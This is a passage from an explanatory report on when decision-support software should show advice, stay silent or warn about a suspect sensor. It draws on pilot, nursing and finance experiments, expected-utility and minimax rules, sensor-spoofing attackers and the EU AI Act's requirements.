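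Those utilities are optimistic guesses. Advice and a warning are each worth 57.1 units at *f* = 0.143. A middle option worth less than that at the same point is never the best choice. Neither icing experiment tested this kind of display.

### Showing how confident the aid is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, kept the icing advice on the screen and varied what pilots knew about its reliability. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group also saw the aid's current confidence, which changed during the flight, and a record of its earlier values.

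Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

An invented example shows why overall reliability is not enough. Suppose an aid that is right 70% of the time is right in 95% of the cases where its confidence is high and 45% of those where it is low, and that the two are equally common. With the stall rates from the first experiment, a pilot who always follows the aid stalls 39% of the time, and one who always ignores it stalls 30% of the time. A pilot who follows it only when its confidence is high does better than either:

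0.5 × (0.95 × 18.1% + 0.05 × 88.9%) + 0.5 × 30% = 25.8%

A gate could get the same result by withholding the less reliable half of the advice. Showing pilots the aid's confidence instead lets them use information the aid lacks, but it also gives them one more thing to interpret in an emergency.

The reversals matter because the utilities in the invented tank's table apply only if an operator who starts adding nitrogen continues. Suppose that half of the operators who follow bad advice notice the aid's confidence falling and stop early enough that their outcome is worth −60 units instead of −200. The average utility of advice with a faulty sensor then rises to −130, and the threshold for warning rises from 0.143 to 0.19. Engineers could therefore show advice at somewhat higher fault probabilities if operators can easily reverse the action it recommends.

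All of this works only if the displayed confidence accounts for sensor faults.

### Wrong predictions in intensive care

The pilots had little independent evidence about the ice. Nurses in a much larger experiment could see the patient's data, but wrong predictions still misled them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes this experiment for general readers. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) identifies their journal paper as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025.

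Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed better if they gave higher ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and lower ratings to the others. Every case came with a display of vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of the display: the data alone, with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant signs, and with both.

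Participants performed 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, but 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but when nurses saw its misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

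Good's theorem applies only to people who weigh evidence correctly, and these participants gave a prediction too much weight when the patient's data contradicted it. Morey and colleagues concluded that the participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. This weakens the case for leaving doubtful advice on the screen and trusting the operator to compare it with other readings.

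Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. Together with the icing results, this suggests that highlighted data helps people less than a verdict does when the software is right, but also harms them less when it is wrong. Highlighting would therefore suit a moderate fault probability, where neither full advice nor a full warning is clearly better.

If the gains and losses are on the same scale, the percentages also imply that a prediction is worth showing only when the chance that it is badly misleading is below a threshold of roughly 53 ÷ (53 + 120) = 0.31 to 67 ÷ (67 + 96) = 0.41. These figures come from the algorithm's best and worst predictions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary errors. They also measure ratings of concern, and a hospital would usually regard a missed emergency as much worse than needless concern.

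Wrong predictions also sharply reduced performance in every experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), which asked people to match faces. Mistakes had no consequences for those participants, so they may have agreed with the AI too readily. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs. Wrong predictions misled them in some cases but had no significant effect in others.

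The effect may have been milder in the diagnosis study because participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The face-matching researchers suggest using AI as a second opinion in this way. At the hypothetical tank, the software could ask the operator to estimate the pressure before showing any advice. But this would delay good advice as well as bad, and it would help little if the operator consulted the same stuck sensor.

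### How silence affects later advice

If a gate sometimes withholds advice, people may treat its next recommendation differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment, fixing their hypotheses and participant exclusion rules before collecting data. Two of them had helped design the selective adviser that did well with simulated people.

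The study recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 455 who passed its checks. Each person made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Participants first chose an answer, then saw a message from the AI and could change their choice. Every question had two good answers, and any answer the AI recommended was one of these two. Participants never found out whether their answers were right.

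For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the third to sixth questions, chosen at random, and displayed only "No advice available." The instructions had told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. The other group received advice on every question. On the last two questions both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended answer:

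| Participants | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Felt expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The people who "felt expert" were roughly the top 30% by self-rated financial skill. Silence affected them differently from the others (*p* = 0.016), although the fall among the others could easily be due to chance. The others outnumbered them three to one, so the two changes almost cancel out in the whole sample. A company that tracked only average acceptance might conclude that silence had no effect.

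Silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. Among people who felt expert and whose first answer was wrong, acceptance rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, after their first experience of silence. In the group that always received advice, it fell from 57% to 41% at the corresponding point. People's reactions to silence depended on how expert they felt, and their actual accuracy did not predict those reactions.

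Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. People who considered themselves experts rated the effort of dealing with the AI's advice at 2.1 out of 5 when it was sometimes silent and 2.6 when it always advised, while the others reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point rise in acceptance. They also tested a version of Noti and Chen's scarcity effect, in which rarer advice seems more credible, but found no sign that silence raised people's confidence in the AI, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

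Because the silences were random and the advice was always appropriate, better selection of advice cannot explain the result. However, the groups also differed in another way. When the other group got its two silences, the group that always received advice was advised to choose the other good answer, which was pointless for anyone who had already chosen well. This could have irritated people who considered themselves experts, although those the AI disagreed with more often did not accept less advice later.

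The experiment did not involve sensor faults, and greater acceptance is useful only if the advice is better than what people would do alone. Suppose that silence raises acceptance at the invented tank from 38.2% to 53.3% for both good and bad advice, and that operators who reject advice get the same outcome as they would have if the system had stayed silent. The higher acceptance then increases the expected utility of advising by 3 units at *f* = 0.05, but reduces it by 1.5 units at *f* = 0.2. A gate that stays silent when it detects a fault could therefore make people more likely to follow bad advice caused by the faults it misses.

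### False warnings and missed faults

A gate can warn about a healthy sensor or fail to warn about a faulty one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes Joachim Meyer's distinction between two responses that these errors affect. *Compliance* is how people respond when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* is how they respond when it is silent. An ideal operator's compliance would depend on how often alarms are true, and their reliance would depend on how often silence is safe.

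Suppose the hypothetical tank's automatic check has two settings. The sensitive one catches 90% of faults and flags 5% of healthy sensors, as before. The strict one catches 60% and flags 0.5%. With faults in 1% of sensors, the results for 10,000 sensors are:

| Setting | Warnings | Share of warnings that are true | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| Strict | about 110 | 55% | 40 |

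An ideal operator would respond more readily to a warning from the strict check and rely a little less on the absence of one. But people do not keep the two responses separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that false alarms reduced both compliance (responding to warnings) and reliance (trusting the absence of a warning), whereas misses reduced only reliance.

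Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared the effects of false alarms and misses on people flying simulated drones in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. One group monitored the aircraft's systems without help. Another had alerts that were always right. The other two had alerts that were only 60% reliable, prone to false alarms in one group and to misses in the other. All the participants also had to complete a demanding mission and watch the ground, while the researchers tracked where they looked. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction. Other experiments have found that false alarms mainly damage compliance and misses mainly damage reliance, with some overlap.

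The earlier calculation of alarm fatigue reduced only the value of warnings, but this overlap adds another loss. If false warnings also reduce reliance, operators will start checking the instruments when the gate has given no warning, and good advice will lose some of its value too.

Suppose that, after many false warnings, half of the invented tank's operators read the mechanical gauge before following any advice. The utility of advising becomes the average of the original utilities of advice and a warning, or 80 − 160*f*. At *f* = 0.01, advice is then worth 78.4 units instead of 97. The threshold stays at 0.143, so an engineer who looked only at the threshold would miss this loss. The loss is also frequent, because the fault probability is usually low. The extra checks do catch some of the faults that the gate misses.

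Missed faults are harmful because operators reasonably stop looking for what the software normally finds. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) discuss the failure to react as a case of "apparent" over-reliance. The qualification matters because the reliance can be reasonable. If the sensitive check above misses one fault in every 900 or so silences, an operator who doesn't inspect the sensor after each silence is behaving sensibly, even when a fault is missed.

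Some alarms are technically correct but still a nuisance. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, distinguishes unjustified alarms from those that persist after a controller has dealt with the problem because the software hasn't detected the solution. A sensor warning that keeps sounding after the operator has read the mechanical gauge would be a similar nuisance. Letting the operator enter the gauge reading would stop the warning and give the software new evidence about *f*.

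### What a warning should contain

In the abstention experiment, "No advice available" gave no reason for the silence and no suggestion about what to do next. This may be harmless when someone is choosing between credit cards on a screen, but an operator with a doubtful pressure sensor needs more. At the invented tank, the warning could read:

"The tank pressure reading is doubtful because it has not changed for 20 minutes while the pump has been running. Do not add nitrogen based on this reading. The pump and nitrogen flow readings passed their checks. Read the mechanical gauge."

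The first sentence of the message names the suspect sensor and the evidence that it is faulty. An operator who knows that a technician has just isolated that sensor can then recognise the cause immediately. Naming the sensor also avoids casting doubt on every instrument in the control room, as a vague message such as "data quality low" would.

The warning's second sentence identifies the advice that the fault affects. The software may also be advising the operator to close a valve because of a separate temperature reading, and that advice is still good. Without that sentence, the operator might reject both recommendations or follow both.

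The third sentence lists what the operator can still use. Saying that these readings "passed their checks" is safer than calling them reliable, because a shared power supply or an attacker could have affected several sensors. The last sentence gives the operator something to do. This may matter most to people who don't feel expert, since they accepted most of the advice they received and would have the most trouble managing without it.

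Aviation guidance supports parts of this design. SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022) recommends that new aircraft detect and announce conflicts in attitude, airspeed and altitude data, and remove invalid or misleading data. Removing doubtful advice also seems safer than adding a caution beside it, because a prediction strongly outweighed contradictory data in the Ohio State experiment. But that experiment did not include an explicit warning that the AI's inputs were faulty, and people might have paid more attention to such a warning than to the contradictory data.

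People also have to notice a warning. For the icing system, Bragg and colleagues designed a strip of light across the pilot's forward view that could extend to surround the affected instrument, to show the pilot first that something had changed and then where. They also tested vibration against the skin with 24 pilots and found it a promising way to convey information about ice without adding to a crowded display. A control room could adapt the light strip by outlining the doubtful reading, so that the operator doesn't have to find the sensor's name in a list of messages.

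### Which numbers the experiments can supply

These experiments provide starting values for some terms in the expected-utility rule and almost nothing for others:

| Term in the rule | What the experiments provide | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of good and bad advice | Stall rates of 18% and 89%, compared with 30% without an aid | The corresponding rates for other equipment, and how bad each outcome is |
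| Acceptance after earlier silence | 53% instead of 38% for people who felt expert; 68% instead of 73% for others | Acceptance of wrong advice, and acceptance by trained operators |
| Response to a sensor warning | False alarms reduce compliance and reliance | How many operators check the sensor, and how this changes over months |
| Fault probability | Nothing | Everything, until the plant inspects its own sensors |

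The gap in the third row is the most serious, because the choice between silence and a warning depends on it. The figures of 60 and 40 units for the invented tank are based on the assumption that every operator who receives a warning reads the mechanical gauge, and none of these experiments tested anything similar.

A training simulator could fill much of this gap. Engineers would give operators advice, a warning or no message, testing each with both a healthy and a faulty sensor, and record what the operators did. If 30% of operators added nitrogen on a false reading when they got no message and 10% did so when warned, about 60 operators in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. A single plant may not employ that many, but several plants with similar equipment could pool their results.

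Short simulator experiments could underestimate the loss from bad advice, and this bias is harder to remove. The icing aid was wrong 30% of the time, so pilots had good reason to be suspicious of it, yet most still stalled when it misled them. A plant's software might be wrong only once a year, and operators who have followed good advice for eleven months will probably be less suspicious than those pilots were.

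## When is a fixed safety rule better than an expected-utility calculation?

A plant whose sensors rarely fail has few records of failures, so the prior (the starting probability of a fault) is often the weakest number in the calculation. It can also decide the result. Suppose the automatic check at the invented tank raises one flag. The gate's decision then depends on which prior the engineers chose:

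| Prior | Fault probability after one flag | Advise | Warn | Better option | Loss from choosing the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.083 | 75.1 | 58.3 | Advise | 16.8 |
| 1% | 0.154 | 53.8 | 56.9 | Warn | 3.1 |
| 2% | 0.269 | 19.4 | 54.6 | Warn | 35.2 |

The two options are equally good when the prior probability of a fault is about 0.92%, but few plants could estimate it that precisely. If engineers inspected 300 similar sensors and found three faulty, their best estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If they found 30 faulty sensors in 3,000, the interval would still include 0.92%, but the wrong choice would lose at most about 18 units.

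An expected-utility calculation can still be used when the prior is in doubt, by averaging the possible priors according to how likely each one seems. If 0.5% and 2% seem equally likely, the average is 1.25%, the fault probability *f* after a flag is 0.186, and the gate should warn. But the engineers must judge how likely each prior is from the same scarce data. If they consider 0.5% four times as likely as 2%, the average falls to 0.8%, *f* falls to 0.127, and the gate should advise.

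### Rules that ignore the fault probability

Two well-known decision rules avoid the problem by using no probabilities. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* compares each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances, calls the shortfall regret, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. On the original table for the invented tank, they give:

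| Option | Worst outcome | Regret if sensor healthy | Regret if sensor faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | −200 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Stay silent | −30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Warn | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under both rules, the system warns, even if a technician tested the sensor a minute ago. If 1% of sensors are faulty (*f* = 0.01), a system that always warns averages 59.8 units per decision, 37.2 fewer than the 97 averaged by one that always advises. Operators would presumably also learn to ignore a system that only ever warns.

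Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin. At the second invented tank, which has large relief vents, the losses from a fault are a tenth of those at the first. Advice then has a largest regret of 24, silence 30 and a warning 40, so minimax regret chooses advice. Maximin still chooses a warning, because the worst outcome after a warning is worth 40 units and the worst after advice is worth 16. Maximin ignores how much better advice is when the sensor works.

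A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the operator of the second tank could also call out a technician to replace the sensor at once, which is worth 80 units if the sensor is faulty and 20 if it is healthy. This raises the best outcome with a faulty sensor from 40 to 80, so the largest regrets become 64 for advice, 47 for silence, 40 for a warning and 80 for the technician. The rule therefore switches to a warning.

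### Fixed limits and simple triggers

A fixed limit on *f* makes some use of the evidence. In the original tank example, suppose the gate warns whenever *f* exceeds 0.05. At *f* = 0.01, it shows the advice and loses nothing. Between 0.05 and the true threshold of 0.143, it is too cautious and loses up to 26 units per decision.

Applying the limit still requires a prior, because the software has to calculate *f*. A rule based directly on what the software observes avoids this requirement. The simplest such rule is to warn whenever the check raises a flag. If the prior is 0.5%, this rule warns too often, but flags are uncommon, so the average loss is only 0.9 units per decision. If the prior is 2%, ignoring every flag loses an average of 2.4 units. An engineer who knows only that the prior is between those figures can therefore use the simple rule and stay close to the best result.

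The simple rule does well because an unflagged sensor is almost certainly healthy at any of these priors and the stakes stay the same.

### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows how the gate works can use it to suppress good advice. Suppose the pressure in the example tank is low and the sensor is working correctly. The attacker alters only the outdoor thermometer that the check relies on. The check raises a flag, the gate replaces "add nitrogen" with a warning, and the plant loses 40 units.

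The gate also protects against a worse attack, in which the attacker falsifies the pressure reading. When the gate catches this, the warning saves 240 units, so the plant still benefits unless attackers can force false flags more than six times as often as the gate catches false readings. In the urgent version of the example, where every delay is more harmful, that ratio falls to 2.5.

Such attacks are awkward to include in the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker is forcing a flag whatever the sensor's condition. With a 1% prior probability of a fault, *f* after a flag falls from 0.154 to 0.133, so the gate should show the advice. But an attacker who worked this out could falsify the pressure reading instead, knowing that one flag would no longer stop the advice. Maximin is easier to justify against an attacker than against rust or dirt, because an attacker who controls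 the reading can choose the worst case.

Garcia, Lin and Meerkov (2012) note in *A Resilient Condition Assessment Monitoring System* that a lack of samples makes attacks hard to characterise, which limits methods that assume a known pattern of disturbance. Their system, which they tested on a simulated power plant, uses different subsets of its sensors at different times, partly at random, so that an attacker cannot easily tell which sensors matter most. They accept that a fixed set of sensors may perform better when disturbances are well understood.

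Their system also reduces the weight of a doubtful reading gradually. For a reading that can be low, normal or high, the probability that it is correct is:

believability = (2 × data quality + 1) ÷ 3

A data quality of 1 gives full belief, 0.7 gives a belief of 0.8, and 0 gives one-third, which is no better than a guess. An attacker who casts slight doubt on a sensor therefore weakens its evidence only slightly. But a gate still has to choose one message, and choosing at random would make that choice harder for both operators and attackers to predict.

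### Decisions that affect later decisions

Choosing the best action for each decision separately can give poor results over many decisions, because a false warning reduces trust in later warnings. Suppose each false warning at the invented tank lowers the value of the next 20 warnings by a quarter of a unit each, for a total of 5 units. With a prior of 1% and one flag, a warning is worth 56.9 units by itself and advice is worth 53.8. But the warning has an 85% chance of being false, so the expected loss of trust lowers its value by 4.2 units, which makes advice the better choice.

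Bad advice also damages trust. If following bad advice once reduces the value of later advice by 50 units in total, the expected value of advising falls by another 7.7 units, and the warning is again the best option. Engineers who count only alarm fatigue will therefore set the threshold too high.

Warnings also provide information, because each one sends an operator to the mechanical gauge, which reveals whether the sensor was faulty. After 100 flags, the plant would have found about 8 faults if the prior were 0.5% and about 27 if it were 2%, a large enough difference to tell the two priors apart. A new plant might reasonably warn on every flag for its first year, even if advice looked slightly better each time, and use the results to set a better rule. If the prior turned out to be 0.5%, those 100 warnings would have lost about 1,700 units, not counting any effect on trust.

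A full solution would work backward from future decisions, as ACAS X does for the seconds before a possible collision. This is harder to do for operators' trust in sensor warnings, because nobody has measured how it changes over months. A fixed rule doesn't solve this, but it keeps the rate of warnings steadier, which makes their effect on operators easier to measure.

### Testing, certification and prediction

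Fixed rules are useful in practice because people can check them. If a gate warns whenever a reading has stayed flat for 20 minutes with the pump running, a tester can try 19 and 21 minutes. An operator can learn the rule from one sentence and notice when the software breaks it. The expected-utility gate's threshold is 0.143 on an ordinary day and 0.032 when people are working beside the tank, so a reading that produces advice in the morning can produce a warning that afternoon.

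Fixed rules and expected-utility calculations can both be repeatable. Cetiner, Kisner and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a First-of-a-Kind Deterministic Decision-Making Tool*, call a system deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and they build the deterministic part of their nuclear control system from utility functions. An expected-utility gate is hard to test because there are so many situations to check. Four inputs with ten levels each give 10,000 combinations. A computer can run them all in moments, but someone has to decide the right answer for each.

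The precalculated table in ACAS X offers one way round this, because engineers can inspect and test it before any aircraft uses it.

The main objection to fixed rules is that each limit implies a trade-off between harms, even if no one has stated it. Under the threshold formula, a limit of 0.05 treats bad advice as 19 times as harmful as a needless warning.

The ratio is 6 at the invented tank on an ordinary day, 30 when people are nearby, and 0.6 at the tank with large vents. The limit is too strict in two of these cases and too lenient in the other. The 20-minute rule also assumes a ratio, though less visibly. If *f* is typically 0.1 by 20 minutes, the rule implies that bad advice is nine times as harmful.

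A fixed rule can also fail in a situation its designers did not consider, as the A330's stall warning did when it stopped sounding at very low measured speeds. A simple rule is easy to test against the cases people think of, but its simplicity doesn't help them find the cases they missed.

### Hard limits around a calculation

Engineers can use both methods in the same plant. Cetiner and colleagues designed a control system for an advanced liquid-metal reactor. One part ranks the possible actions by their likelihood of success. Another uses utility functions to evaluate the plant state each action would lead to, including how close it would be to the limits that trigger the reactor protection system. The design requires the whole control system to be "non-safety-related", so the plant's safety does not depend on the utilities being right.

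The utility functions in the 2015 report have their own safety limit, because each variable scores at most 1 but its score can fall without bound as it moves into a dangerous region. Suppose one action gives three equally weighted variables scores of 1, 1 and 0, and another gives all three 0.6. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the first action wins with an average of 0.67. If the dangerous variable can score −10 instead of 0, the first action averages −2.67 and loses, because the other two variables cannot score high enough to offset it. This system issues commands itself instead of advising an operator. The report presents a design without measuring its benefit, and leaves trials on simple piping examples as the next step.

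A gate for the invented tank could combine the methods as follows:

1. If an independent high-pressure switch has tripped, never show "add nitrogen".
2. If *f* is above 0.25, always warn.
3. Otherwise, calculate *f* for the lowest and highest plausible priors. If both values favour the same option, choose it.
4. If they favour different options, warn.

With priors between 0.5% and 2%, *f* is at most about 0.002 when there is no flag, so the gate shows the advice. After one flag, *f* could be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.269, a range that includes the threshold, so the gate warns. The fourth step applies minimax regret only to the values of *f* consistent with the evidence. In that range, warning loses at most 17 units, whereas advising could lose 35.

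The hard limits can reduce expected utility. The second step makes no difference at the original tank, whose threshold is already lower, but it would lose 21 units at the tank with large vents when *f* = 0.3. Engineers can calculate such losses in advance and decide whether the added predictability is worth them. The tank's regulators and relief vents should work whatever the gate displays.

### What the EU AI Act requires

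The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

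Whether the Act would cover the software at a tank depends on what the tank is for. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A gas supplier's advice software could qualify if its failure would endanger people, but software at a factory that stores solvent for its own use might not. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to separate rules, which must reflect the same requirements by August 2028. It also allows the Commission to limit some requirements where other product law protects people equally well.

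Three articles bear directly on a gate:

- **Transparency.** The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make its output interpretable. The instructions must give the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A stuck sensor is plainly one of these.
- **Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a design that lets people detect anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on recommendations, and disregard the output.
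- **Robustness.** The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted means. Systems must also resist attempts to manipulate them.

None of these articles requires an expected-utility calculation or any other particular rule for withholding advice. The European Commission's text of the neighbouring *Article 9* comes closest to a numerical rule, requiring providers to test systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. This requirement applies to testing, not to each decision in use, so a fixed limit and an expected-utility gate could both pass. A warning fits the articles more easily than silently withholding advice, because operators cannot interpret or overrule a decision they cannot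 see.

The EU AI Act leaves engineers considerable room for judgement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little to address how design and context cause over-reliance. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, call the Act's operational guidance limited. Standards should eventually supply more detail, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's continually updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

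Aviation guidance is more specific about invalid data. SKYbrary's SE034 advises announcing conflicting flight data and removing invalid data, which is a fixed rule and doesn't call for an expected-utility calculation either. Designers still have to decide how far apart two airspeeds must be before one counts as invalid. A limit of 10 knots would give more false warnings but miss fewer faults than a limit of 30.
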